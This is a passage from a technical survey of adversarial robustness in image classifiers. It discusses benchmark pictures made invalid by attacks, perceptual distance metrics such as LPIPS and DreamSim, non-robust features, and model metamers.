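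Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, found the problem at a perturbation limit of 8/255. To learn why the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was still only about 71%, they trained more than 200 networks and fitted formulas that predict robustness from network size and the amount and quality of training data. According to these formulas, robust accuracy levels off near 90%, regardless of computing power.

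To find out what caused this ceiling, they examined the failures of their best model, which had reached a record 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack. It failed on 2,629 of the 10,000 test pictures. Its clean accuracy was 93.68%, so it misclassified 632 of these without any attack.

Three members of the research team labelled the attacked versions of all 2,629 pictures, marking each answer as low or high confidence, and then labelled the originals. The published figures imply that they were right on about 64% of the attacked pictures. Bartoldson and colleagues describe this as 25% lower than on the originals, so people also got about 11% of the originals wrong if the 25% is a difference in percentage points, or about 15% if it is a proportion. GPT-4 also labelled the attacked versions and was right on 44% of them.

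Bartoldson and colleagues counted a picture as valid if at least two of the four labellers gave the original label, or if one gave it with high confidence. They meant this rule to allow for lucky guesses. It left 1,902 valid pictures and 727 invalid ones. In 39% of the invalid pictures, the model and most of the labellers chose the same wrong class. The researchers call these pictures "deceptive" and call the rest, which show no clear object, "ambiguous".

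The count of 727 is approximate. All three people belonged to the team studying the problem, and the pictures are only 32 pixels wide. Some of the 727 were probably hard to recognise even before the attack, since people misread more than a tenth of the originals. GPT-4's vote could only lower the count, because it could make a picture valid when just one person had recognised it, and with low confidence. These uncertainties affect the total more than the main finding, because mistakes on the originals cannot explain why every labeller did at least 21% worse on the attacked versions.

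Training can also involve invalid pictures. In an example from Bartoldson and colleagues, the weaker attack used in adversarial training has turned a picture of a horse into something between a horse and a dog. The picture is still labeled "horse", so the network learns to ignore part of what distinguishes the two animals. In this way, adversarial training could produce the excessive invariance that Tramèr and colleagues measured on digits.

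A similar effect appeared with another defence, which combines predictions from several layers of a network and several resolutions of the picture. Other researchers had reported an attack that reduced its robustness almost to zero, but Stanislav Fort's *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* showed that this result came from a programming error. The attack ran in up to 20 rounds and measured the 8/255 limit from the previous round's picture instead of the original, so the total change could reach 160/255. In a preliminary test with the limit enforced, the defence kept more than 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR with 100 classes.

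When the corrected attack succeeded, it sometimes also changed what people saw. At a lecture in November 2024, Fort showed the audience two attacked pictures and a short list of possible classes. Most people called an altered house a road and an altered sea a mountain, which were the attack's target labels. Fort had selected the pictures, a short list makes agreement more likely, and the paper gives no vote counts. The demonstration shows that such pictures exist at 8/255, but it gives little evidence of how common they are.

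### The pictures nobody checked

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that people would score 90.46% on the full set of attacked pictures, close to the ceiling their formulas predict. The three people got about 1,675 of the 2,629 pictures right on average. The estimate then adds the other 7,371, on which the model had withstood the attack, as if people would label every one of them correctly:

(1,675 + 7,371) / 10,000 ≈ 90.46%.

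For this reason they present the estimate as an upper bound. It falls by about 0.74 percentage points for every 1% of the 7,371 pictures that people would misread. If people misread 5% of them, the estimate would be 86.8% and would no longer closely match the predicted ceiling.

The assumption is reasonable as a first approximation, because the 7,371 unchecked pictures were probably easier to begin with and AutoAttack was designed to change the model's answer, not the appearance of the object. But these are the only pictures among which the study could have found an invariance adversarial example, in which people see a different class while the model keeps the original label. Each such picture would lower the human score. It would also mean that the model's score of 73.71% is too high, because the model was marked correct when it had missed a real change.

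Checking the 7,371 pictures would still not reveal the full extent of the problem, because it would count only the invariance failures that AutoAttack happened to produce. AutoAttack searches for changes that alter the model's answer, whereas Tramèr and colleagues searched for changes that alter people's answers.

The human estimate also measures something different from the model's score, because AutoAttack designed each picture to fool the model, not the people who later viewed it. As Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge, the figures do not measure how people would do if an attacker targeted them directly.

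### The leading scores in 2026

The 2024 model still ranked first on RobustBench in April 2026, with 73.71%. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) also lists it first. The higher figure of 75.28% that Bunzel gives for CIFAR-10 belongs to MeanSparse, which adds an operation to the same model. A stronger attack lowers MeanSparse to 73.10%, and RobustBench ranks it second.

Two higher results are not on that list. Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) reported 74.97% under AutoAttack in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, using a transformer instead of the convolutional networks that lead the ranking. Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026) reached 76.63% without any adversarial training in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*. Their model starts from random internal values each time it runs, so they tested it with AutoAttack-rand,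 a version that averages over repeated runs. They do not treat the result as directly comparable with the leaderboard.

All of these scores count the original label as correct for every attacked picture. The top two models on RobustBench are 0.61 percentage points apart, while invalid pictures made up 7.27% of the test set for the leading model. Attacks on another model will produce a different number of invalid pictures, which nobody has counted. Attacks on models that respond to the same features as people may well produce the most, since Bartoldson and colleagues cite work by Gaziv and colleagues in which attacks on robust networks fooled people more easily. If so, the ranking puts the most human-like models at a disadvantage.

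### Whether removing invalid pictures repairs the benchmark

Bartoldson and colleagues propose leaving invalid pictures out of the test. This raises their model's score from 73.71% to 79.49%, or 7,371 correct answers out of 9,273. The model had got all the excluded pictures wrong, so its score could only go up.

On the deceptive pictures, about 284 in all, the model gave the same answer as most of the people. If people are the oracle, the error-region definition implies that their new label is correct, so the model's answers were right. Counting these answers as correct instead of excluding them, and excluding only the ambiguous pictures, gives 7,655 correct answers out of 9,557, or 80.1%.

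The correction barely changes the gap between the model and people. People's estimated score also rises, from 90.46% to 96.46%, so the model is 16.8 percentage points behind them before the correction and 17.0 points behind afterwards. But the correction brings both scores closer to 100%. On the uncorrected benchmark, a model that answered exactly as people do would still appear to fail on about a tenth of the pictures.

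The list of 727 pictures also cannot serve as a permanent correction, because an attack on another model might make different ones invalid. Each new model would need its own labelling, which in this study took 15,774 answers from three people, including those for the original pictures. Lowering the limit would take less work and leave fewer invalid pictures, but it would exclude from the test larger changes that people cannot see or would consider irrelevant.

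Evaluators can also keep the original label even when people see something else. Scoring altered images then requires no human judgement, but a model may have to identify a horse in an image where the attack has left too little evidence of one.

Removing invalid pictures brings human judgement into the definition, though it was already there indirectly because the limit was meant to keep the label that people would give. The filter explicitly checks that this label is kept, which is the meaning premise from the circular argument. This improves comparisons between models because the filter does not guarantee that any model will pass, and a model that fails on the remaining pictures has missed something that people could still recognise.

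The filter makes the measure of human accuracy circular. If a picture were valid only when all three labellers recognised it, their accuracy on the valid pictures among the 2,629 would be 100%, whatever the attack had done. The study used a looser rule, under which one confident labeller was enough and the other two could be wrong, which is why the estimate is 96.46% rather than 100%. The human score therefore depends partly on how strict the rule is. Having a separate group take the test would avoid marking people against their own answers, but the two groups see in much the same way, so the filter would still remove most of the pictures likely to fool the test group.

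## Distance measures built to match human perception

A perceptual metric is meant to exclude invalid pictures during the attack, rather than relying on people to filter them out afterwards. It replaces the pixel norm with a distance that should be small when two pictures look alike to people and large when they do not. The attacker's limit is still written d(x, x′) ≤ ε, but d is now the perceptual distance.

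### How LPIPS works

An early metric of this kind, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares the average brightness, contrast and pattern of light and dark in matching small windows of two pictures, then averages the results over all windows. Its formula is fixed rather than learned from data. It works poorly on pictures that differ in geometry, such as a picture and a slightly shifted copy, because its designers did not have such differences in mind.

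Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, proposed a learned alternative called LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity). It uses a network that someone has already trained for another task, usually classifying photographs, and works in four steps:

1. Pass both pictures through the network. Each layer produces a grid of positions, with a list of numbers (activations) at each position. Every number in the list belongs to a channel, which responds to a particular visual pattern.
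2. Rescale the list at each position so that its squares add up to 1.
3. Subtract one picture's list from the other's, multiply each difference by a weight for its channel, and add up the squares.
4. Average the result over all positions in a layer, then add up the layers.

As a formula, this is

d(x, x₀) = Σₗ (1 / HₗWₗ) Σₕ,𝓌 ‖ wₗ ⊙ (ŷˡₕ𝓌 − ŷˡ₀ₕ𝓌) ‖₂².

Here ŷ and ŷ₀ are the rescaled activations of the two pictures, Hₗ and Wₗ are the height and width of layer l's grid, wₗ holds the channel weights, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Suppose a layer has two channels, with activations at one position of (3, 4) for the original picture and (4, 3) for the altered one. Rescaling gives (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), so each channel differs by 0.2. With both weights at 1, this position contributes 0.08. If the second weight is 0.5, it contributes 0.05. If the altered picture's activations were (6, 8)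 instead, the position would contribute nothing, because rescaling removes the overall strength of the response.

To fit the weights, Zhang and colleagues showed people a 64-by-64-pixel patch with two distorted versions and asked which version was closer to the original. They then adjusted the weights so that the two LPIPS distances predicted these choices, leaving the network itself unchanged. For the VGG network, this meant fitting 1,472 weights. Retraining the whole network on the choices worked better on distortions similar to those people had judged, but worse on the output of real image-processing software.

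Averaged over six test sets, L2 matched people's choices 63.2% of the time and SSIM 63.1%. Activations from AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, reached 68.9% before any fitting, while people agreed with one another 73.9% of the time. A metric can score higher than people's agreement with one another. If four people in five choose the same version, a metric that also selects it scores 80%, but two randomly chosen answers match only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²).

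### Similar, indistinguishable or in the same class

People can judge whether two pictures look similar, whether they can tell them apart, and whether they would give them the same label, and these judgments often differ. A sloppy 4 may look similar to a 9, though anyone can tell the two apart and would label them differently. Photographs of two pandas may look quite different and still share a label.

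Similarity is the least definite of the three because it depends on which aspect of the pictures is compared, whereas the question of whether they are identical has a correct answer. Zhang and colleagues ask, for example, whether a red circle is more like a red square, which shares its colour, or a blue circle, which shares its shape. *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* (2026) lets the user name the relevant aspect in words, such as lighting, pose or background.

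Two pictures that nobody can tell apart can still have different labels if the majority decides the label. For example, a series of pictures could turn a panda into a gibbon in steps too small to see. Most people would call the first picture a panda and the last one a gibbon, so the majority's answer must change somewhere between two neighbouring pictures that look the same.

DreamSim, a later metric, measures similarity in a broader sense than LPIPS does. In *DreamSim*, Fu, Tamir and colleagues (2023) used an image generator to make sets of three pictures, each set from a single prompt of the form "An image of a" followed by a category. People chose which of two pictures was more similar to the third. Since all three showed the same category, the choice had to depend on features like pose, layout and colour. Fu and colleagues started with 100,000 sets and kept only the 20,019 that had at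 least six answers, all in agreement.

DreamSim joins the outputs of three large vision models and measures the angle between the results for two pictures. Training adjusts the models so that the picture people chose comes out closer than the other by a margin of 0.05. The trained metric agreed with people on 96.16% of the test sets. This score is not comparable with the LPIPS scores, because Fu and colleagues removed the sets on which people disagreed.

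| Metric | What people supplied for training | What they judged |
|---|---|---|
| SSIM | Nothing | Nothing |
| LPIPS with fitted weights | Photograph labels for the network, choices between patches for the weights | Labels, then similarity |
| LPIPS without fitted weights | Photograph labels for the network | Labels |
| DreamSim | Choices between generated pictures, for the final tuning | Similarity |

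Both research teams used judgements about whether two pictures were distinguishable only to check these metrics, not to train them. Zhang and colleagues found that metrics that were good at predicting which of two pictures people would judge closer to a reference were also good at predicting whether people would see two pictures as the same, with a correlation of 0.93. Training on similarity therefore helps with both tasks, but it does not give the distance below which people see no difference.

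A good measure of similarity can also be unsuitable for setting an attack limit. *Learning a Maximum Entropy Model for Visual Textures using Diffusion* (2026) tested whether metrics rate two crops of the same texture as more similar than a crop and a generated imitation. DreamSim did so more consistently than LPIPS. But people can easily tell two crops of the same gravel apart because the stones are in different places. *Benchmarking Image Similarity Metrics for Novel View Synthesis Applications* (2025) describes DreamSim as promising for scenes rendered from new angles, where the overall content matters more than slight differences in pixels. An attack limit meant to keep changes invisible needs a metric that detects those slight differences.

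### Training against a perceptual metric

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, used LPIPS to define a threat model, which is a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and is allowed to change. Ideally, the attacker could make any change that people cannot see. That would require the true perceptual distance d* and a threshold ε*, which may vary from picture to picture, and nobody can compute d*. In their neural perceptual threat model, the attacker can instead make any change that satisfies

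d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂ ≤ ε,

where φ(x) is a single long list of the rescaled activations from every layer, adjusted for the size of each layer. This is the square root of the LPIPS formula with every weight set to 1. They left out the fitted weights to avoid needing a dataset of human choices.

Their strongest attack searches for a picture that the classifier gets wrong, with a penalty for exceeding the LPIPS limit. If the result still exceeds the limit, the attack multiplies the penalty by ten and searches again. Perceptual adversarial training uses a faster version of this attack to produce its training pictures, but otherwise follows the method of Mądry and colleagues.

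To check the metric, Laidlaw and colleagues showed people an original photograph and an altered version for one second each, with a quarter-second gap, and asked whether the two were the same. The altered pictures came from seven kinds of attack at three strengths each. People called identical pairs "different" only 4.1% of the time. An attack's average LPIPS distance, computed with AlexNet, correlated at 0.94 with the share of its pairs that people called different. Even LPIPS computed with an untrained network correlated better than L2.

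This correlation is good evidence that LPIPS can compare how visible different kinds of attack are, but weaker evidence about individual pictures, because it is between averages for whole attacks. When Sen and colleagues had people adjust changes to three photographs, a distance based on a network's internal features did no better than the best pixel norm.

The training results, on a set of 100 ImageNet classes, were also good. The column for all five attacks counts a picture only if the classifier withstood L-infinity, L2, spatial distortion, recolouring and changes to the JPEG encoding:

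| Training | Clean pictures | L-infinity attack | All five attacks | Strongest LPIPS attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, L-infinity | 81.7% | 55.7% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, L2 | 75.3% | 46.1% | 12.3% | 0.5% |
| Perceptual | 72.6% | 45.0% | 32.5% | 2.4% |

Perceptual training gave by far the best protection against the five attacks together, although it used none of them. Laidlaw and colleagues explain this by showing that attacks that are about equally visible have similar LPIPS distances but very different pixel norms. A single LPIPS limit can therefore cover many kinds of change, while a pixel-norm limit that did the same would be so large that training would fail.

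Perceptual training lowered clean accuracy by 16.5 percentage points compared with ordinary training, and it scored lower than L-infinity training against the L-infinity attack. The 2.4% is more troubling because it means perceptual training gave almost no protection against the strongest attack within its own threat model. Most of this failure probably lies with the classifier. The metric could be partly at fault if the attack found pictures that were close under LPIPS but that people could easily tell apart. But in the same-or-different test, this attack's changes were no more visible than those from other attacks in the same strength group.

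### The metric can be fooled too

Neural networks that measure distance are vulnerable to adversarial examples, just like those that assign labels. In *LipSim*, Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues (2023) attacked DreamSim by slightly changing the reference picture in each set of three. DreamSim's agreement with human judgments fell from 96.16% to 46.27% when the change had an L2 size of 0.5, and to 0.93% at a size of 2. On a 224 by 224 picture, an L2 size of 2 is about 1.3/255 per value if spread evenly, which is below the JND formula's threshold on every background.

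They also altered 500 ImageNet pictures to move DreamSim's output for each as far as possible from its output for the original. Changes with an L2 size of 1 raised the average distance from 0 to about 0.6, which they consider large for DreamSim. In their illustrations, pictures that looked identical were as far apart by this measure as pictures of different things.

Errors also occur in the other direction. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, started with a plain grey picture and changed it so that the output of CLIP, one of the models inside DreamSim, was as close as possible to its output for a chosen photograph. The result looked like noise to people, even though CLIP's measure placed it near the photograph.

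If the metric overstates a distance, a robustness test leaves out a change that people cannot see, so the classifier may look more robust than it is. If the metric understates a distance, the test admits a change that people can see, and perhaps one that gives the picture a new class, so the classifier may look less robust than it is. An attack that searches within the metric's limit is likely to find changes whose distance the metric understates, because they leave it more room to alter the picture.

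Researchers use a metric because they cannot ask people about every altered picture. But the metric can also misjudge altered pictures, and showing that it has done so requires an independent standard, which again comes from people. A second network could check the metric, but that network would need checking too.

The problem is most direct in one version of perceptual training, in which the classifier being trained also computes the LPIPS distance. If the classifier reacts strongly to a tiny change, the change counts as large and may fall outside the limit, so training may omit the changes to which the classifier is most sensitive. Laidlaw and colleagues still got better results against the five attacks with this version on the ImageNet classes (32.5%, compared with 25.5% with a separate AlexNet), though worse results on CIFAR-10. They used a separate AlexNet to set the limit when testing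 both versions.

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric* (Severo, Theis and Ballé, 2023) describes a metric that uses no neural network and needs no prior training. Instead, it solves a weighted least-squares problem for each picture. People are still needed, because only their judgements can show whether the resulting distances match perception.

Perceptual metrics are still useful despite the regress. People can check a sample of the pictures an attack produces, as they did in the same-or-different test, and the metric can make the millions of comparisons between those checks. But the check applies only to the attacks sampled, and a new attack may exploit errors in the metric that earlier attacks did not.

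### Robust metrics and their costs

One response is to make the metric itself harder to fool. R-LPIPS applies adversarial training to LPIPS, using the same human choices between distorted patches. LipSim, from Ghazanfari and colleagues, instead limits how far the network's output can move:

‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖₂ ≤ ‖δ‖₂.

The distance from x to any other picture then cannot change by more than the L2 size of the perturbation. This also guarantees that some of the metric's choices between two pictures stay the same under small perturbations. Suppose one picture is 0.20 from the reference, another is 0.30 from it, and the network's outputs for these two pictures are 0.5 apart. The metric's choice cannot change until the perturbation of the reference reaches an L2 size of 0.2, which is the 0.1 difference between the two distances divided by 0.5.

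Under an attack of L2 size 2, LipSim kept 72.2% agreement with people, while DreamSim had almost none. Without an attack, LipSim agreed with people only 85.6% of the time, about ten points less than DreamSim. Its guarantees are also modest. One version, with 82.9% agreement on unaltered pictures, had a guaranteed score of 66.4% for an L2 size of 36/255. Spread evenly over a 224 by 224 picture, a change of that size is less than a tenth of one 8-bit step per value. At three times that size, the guaranteed score was 23.5%.

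Croce and colleagues avoided much of the loss on unaltered pictures. They further trained CLIP and DINO, another model inside DreamSim, so that the output for a perturbed picture stayed close to the original model's output for the clean one. This step used no human similarity choices. The table shows agreement with people on the generated pictures from DreamSim's dataset and on the distorted patches from the LPIPS dataset, before and during an L-infinity attack at 4/255:

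| Model | Generated pictures | Under attack | Distorted patches | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.1% | 0.0% | 69.1% | 0.0% |
| Robust CLIP | 91.1% | 71.8% | 74.1% | 20.3% |
| DINO | 90.2% | 1.1% | 71.5% | 0.1% |
| Robust DINO | 90.9% | 72.2% | 74.4% | 23.7% |

Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on clean images, but it improved the CLIP metric's agreement with human judgments. After further training on human choices, the robust CLIP metric was competitive with DreamSim on clean images. It can also help filter out unsafe images, with about 75% accuracy at a perturbation size of 8/255, compared with less than 40% for the competing metrics.

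The results for distorted patches are much weaker, and robust metrics have improved least on them. Under attack, even robust DINO made the wrong choice more than three-quarters of the time. Comparisons of these patches matter most for setting an attack limit, because their blur, noise and similar distortions are more like adversarial perturbations than DreamSim's generated pictures are.

All of these tests and guarantees also use a pixel norm to measure the attack on the metric, although the metric was meant to replace such norms. The 2025 work trains a model to ignore any change up to 4/255. People in the bird survey often noticed changes of that size, so the model learns to ignore some changes that people can see. That may be harmless if the metric measures similarity, but it is a fault if the metric measures whether people can tell two pictures apart.

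### Why a perfect metric would be a perfect classifier

Better training could reduce these errors, but Tramèr and colleagues proved that a distance perfectly aligned with the oracle would already solve the classification task. They also proved that a perfect classifier yields an aligned distance, which is 0 between two inputs if the classifier gives them the same label and 1 if it does not.

Distance in this construction depends on labels, not appearance, so two pandas that look nothing alike are at distance 0, while a 4 and a 9 that differ by one stroke are at distance 1. Under any aligned distance, a sloppy 4 must be closer to every other 4, however differently written, than to the 9 it resembles. A metric that exactly matched human judgements of similarity would therefore not be aligned. The lemma concerns only labels, so it does not rule out a metric that perfectly predicts whether people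 can tell two pictures apart.

It also does not rule out a useful approximation. Suppose a distance is right 99% of the time about which of two randomly chosen pictures belongs to the same class as a third. With ten classes and one stored example of each, copying the label of the nearest example takes nine such comparisons for each new picture, so the label is wrong at most 9% of the time on average. With 1,000 classes it takes 999 comparisons, and the same calculation no longer limits the error rate. An attacker can also search for the 1% of cases that the distance gets wrong, rather than choosing pictures at random.

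## Adversarial vulnerability as a difference in invariances

A distance that is 0 between any two inputs with the same label does no more than sort inputs into groups. Researchers can also study these groups directly. An observer, whether a person or a network, has an invariance wherever it gives the same response to different inputs. If g(x) is the response to an input x, the inputs that the observer treats like x form the set

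S(x) = {x′ : g(x′) = g(x)}.

When the response is a label, this set contains every picture with the same label as x. A smaller set contains only the pictures the observer cannot tell apart from x. Vision researchers call these metamers, and the two yellow lights with different spectra are a standard example.

*Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) uses such sets to describe adversarial examples. An adversarial example is a human metamer of the original picture that falls outside the set of pictures to which the network gives the original's label. A network is robust if that set contains all the human metamers. On this view, an adversarial example shows that the human and machine sets differ, but not which observer is wrong. The network separates two pictures that people group together, and this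 counts as the network's error once people's grouping is the standard.

The sets can also differ in the other direction, as with invariance adversarial examples. A robust network's set may contain every human metamer of a cat photograph along with many images of static.

No classifier can avoid having invariances, so they are not a fault in themselves. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks*, count the independent directions in which a tiny change to the input leaves a smooth function's output almost the same. There are d − r, where d is the number of input values and r is the rank of the function's Jacobian, the table of rates at which each output changes with each input. The rank cannot exceed the number of outputs, so an ImageNet network that turns 150,528 values into 1,000 scores has at least 149,528 such directions around any picture.

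### Predictive patterns that people do not use

Ilyas and colleagues traced the difference between the human and machine sets to the training data. They call any function f from a picture to a number a feature. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label, and robustly useful if this remains true after the worst permitted change δ:

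useful: E[y · f(x)] > 0

robustly useful: E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0.

Suppose y · f(x) averages 0.5 for a feature f, and an attacker can lower it by 0.8. The feature helps on ordinary pictures, but under attack it averages −0.3 and points to the wrong class. Ordinary training rewards features only for predicting the label on ordinary pictures, so networks learn features like this one along with robust ones. Ilyas and colleagues write that, to a classifier, a tail or ears are "no more natural" than any other equally predictive feature.

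They also analysed a mathematical model of the problem, which a small example can illustrate. Each input is a pair of numbers, which average 1 and 0.1 in one class and −1 and −0.1 in the other. Within each class, the standard deviation is 1 for the first number and 0.05 for the second.

| Classifier | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under an attack of L2 size 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Most accurate, relies mainly on the second number | 98.7% | 9% |
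| Uses only the first number | 84.1% | 78.8% |

The second number is excellent evidence, but a small change can reverse it. The change is small in L2, at a fifth of the first number's standard deviation, but large relative to the second number's usual variation, at four times its standard deviation. Ilyas and colleagues prove that vulnerability in their model comes from this mismatch between the attacker's measure of distance and the way the data vary.

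Their best-known experiment tested whether real pictures contain such evidence. They took each training picture, chose another class as the target, and added a small perturbation that made an ordinary network give the target label. They then relabelled the picture with the target class. To a person, the resulting training set looks like clear photographs with wrong labels. They trained a new network on it and tested that network on untouched photographs with their correct labels:

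| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet (a few broad classes) |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Target class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Same target for every picture of a class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row has the lowest scores but is the strongest evidence. With random targets, the perturbation might add a faint trace of a visible feature. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, give the example of a feature that is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. Random relabelling removes its connection with the labels, but shifting it by 0.1 towards the target restores a weak connection that a network could learn from. With fixed targets, visible features are consistently paired with the wrong label. If every cat is labelled "dog", a network that learned from ears and whiskers would classify the cats in the test set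 as dogs.

In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) obtained a similar result by training on a completely mislabelled set of unaltered pictures, and concluded that the relabelling experiment is a special case of learning from a model's errors. Engstrom and colleagues accept the comparison but see it as support, because a network can learn from the errors only because the first model had learned something useful. For example, a model that associates green backgrounds with frogs may label a horse on grass a frog, and a network trained on that mistake learns a connection between green and frogs that often holds.

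In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the fragile features from the training pictures. For each training picture, they took an unrelated picture and adjusted its pixels until the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network responded to both in the same way. An ordinary network trained on the adjusted pictures had good accuracy both with and without an attack. But *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reported that such a network had only limited robustness under AutoAttack, so this half of the evidence is weaker than it first seemed.

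Ilyas and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples are a "fundamentally human phenomenon", because people chose the notion of similarity under which the useful features count as fragile.

### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

The main objection is that some adversarial examples contain no useful pattern. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built such examples by attacking one CIFAR-10 network while requiring ten others to keep the original label. With an L-infinity limit of 8/255, the attack succeeded on its target network 98.6% of the time, but its examples produced the same wrong label on a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time. Examples from ordinary PGD did so 52.1% of the time.

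Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment, using the next class in the list as the target. A network trained on the new adversarial examples classified 2.5% of ordinary test pictures correctly and gave the shifted label on 75.9%, so it had learned from the visible objects and their wrong labels. A network trained on PGD examples was correct on 23.7% and gave the shifted label on 40.4%, so the visible objects still had more influence than the hidden patterns. At a larger L2 limit, the hidden patterns had slightly more influence, with 33.2% correct and 27.3% given the shifted label.

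A second demonstration uses all-black and all-white pictures with a little pixel noise, a tenth of them mislabeled. With pixel values from −1 to 1, a simple classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. But a network trained until it also reproduced the wrong labels changed its answer on almost every test picture after a change of 0.01. A network trained for a single pass through the data was robust. The data had no fragile pattern to learn, so the vulnerability came from overfitting.

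Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never claimed all adversarial examples come from useful features, only that fixing bugs will not remove the ones that do. Their reply holds, and some adversarial examples come from useful features while others do not. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (January 2026) reserves the name "adversarial bugs" for samples that do not directly use such features.

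The distinction matters for the claim that the fault is relative to a human standard. When an attack exploits a pattern that many networks use, those networks classify the input differently from people. If the attack instead exploits a bug in one network, other networks trained on the same data give the same answer as people, so the error can be identified without treating human perception as special.

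Li and colleagues questioned whether even the useful patterns should be called features. They made one set of CIFAR-10 pictures that contained only the patterns an ordinary network uses, and another that contained only those a robust network uses. They trained new networks on each set in four ways, three of which learn from pictures without labels, for example by filling in hidden patches. In the worst of the four cases, training on the robust patterns gave 79.1% of the accuracy that the same method achieved with the original pictures, while training on the non-robust patterns gave 30.7%. Li and colleagues conclude that the non-robust patterns are shortcuts that work mainly for one way of learning.

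This is good evidence that the patterns are less widely useful, but not that they are unreal, since they still predict the labels of new photographs. Li and colleagues also extracted them from networks trained with labels, which may favour that kind of training, although the robust patterns came from such networks too and transferred well. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) draws a less sharp division, in which some non-robust features respond to small, meaningless-looking patterns that are entangled with robust ones. Those features may be easier to interpret than the perturbations make them seem.

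### Model metamers

Adversarial examples reveal differences that a network detects and people do not. To find differences that people detect and a network ignores, researchers use model metamers, inputs that produce nearly the same activations as a natural picture or sound at a chosen stage of a network. Feather, Durango and colleagues (2019), in *Metamers of neural networks reveal divergence from human perceptual systems*, tested whether people could recognise them, and the 2023 study extended the test to many more networks. The method resembles the one Ilyas and colleagues used to make robust training pictures:

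1. Show the network a natural picture and record the activations at one stage.
2. Start a new picture as white noise and measure how far its activations are from the recorded ones.
3. Change its pixels by gradient descent to reduce that distance, leaving the network's weights alone.
4. Continue until the activations match closely and the network gives both pictures the same label.

Each stage receives only the output of earlier stages, so a match at one stage carries through to all later ones.

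In the 2023 study, people assigned each picture to one of 16 categories, so guessing would be right about 6% of the time. They recognised metamers from early stages of the networks, which looked much like the originals. Recognition fell at later stages and was close to chance at the last ones, although the networks still labelled the metamers correctly. The same happened with networks trained without labels and with two speech networks, whose late-stage metamers sounded like noise.

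Late-stage metamers look like noise because the search starts from noise and removes little of it. An early stage preserves most of the detail in a picture, so only a similar picture can match it. Later stages discard more detail, so the search only has to correct what still affects the stage's response. People can't make out the object through the remaining noise, which makes no difference to the network.

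The test is fair even though the search starts from noise. If a network ignored only what people also ignore when they name an object, all its metamers would be recognisable, wherever the search began. The starting point could still affect how large the failure looks. When Feather and colleagues added a preference for smooth pictures to the search, people recognised more of the resulting metamers, though fewer than with an adversarially trained network.

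Adversarial training made visual metamers more recognisable in every case the 2023 study tested, while training with random perturbations of the same size did not. But more robust networks did not reliably have more recognisable metamers. Across a mixed group of 26 networks, robustness and metamer recognisability had a correlation of 0.73, mostly because adversarially trained networks did better on both measures than the others. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31, which was not statistically significant, though the sample was too small to rule out a modest relationship.

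Robustness and recognisable metamers place different requirements on the set of images a network treats as equivalent to the original, so a network can have one without the other. To be robust, the network must include every image that looks identical to the original, while recognisable metamers depend on it excluding images that people would label differently. Adversarial training directly rewards only robustness.

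Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, found a limit to the improvement. They searched for pictures that kept the response of one of a network's output units nearly unchanged but differed as much as possible from a reference picture, either in their pixels or in how a deeper layer of the network represented them. When the difference was in the pixels, people and other networks classified the pictures found for the robust network more easily than those found for the ordinary network. When it was in deeper layers, the robust network's pictures became harder to classify and the ordinary network's became easier, so the advantage shrank.

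Many of these invariances are specific to one network. Feather and colleagues found that other networks, like people, failed to recognise most late-stage metamers from an ordinary network, and that the ones they did recognise were roughly the ones people recognised. In *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) matched the activations of several convolutional networks in turn and obtained recognisable pictures even from late stages. They tested recognition with other networks, not people. Joint metamers from robust transformers, however, looked natural but scored poorly on recognition.

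People may also have individual invariances of this kind. Feather and colleagues could not check, because the search requires access to an observer's internal responses and connections. They think such invariances are unlikely to explain their results, because changes to training and design reduced them in networks, so a recognition system need not have them. The reduction shows that these invariances can be partly avoided, but human vision may still have them.

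### The dimensions of a network's cats

Salvatore and colleagues tried to measure how much larger a network's set is than the human one. For a class c, they take all the inputs to which the network gives a probability above 0.9:

{x ∈ [0, 1]ᴰ : p(c | x) > 0.9},

where D is the number of pixel values. They call this set the network's perceptual manifold. To sample it, they start from random noise and adjust the pixels until the probability passes 0.9. They then estimate the dimension of the samples, mainly with the participation ratio:

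(λ₁ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_D²).

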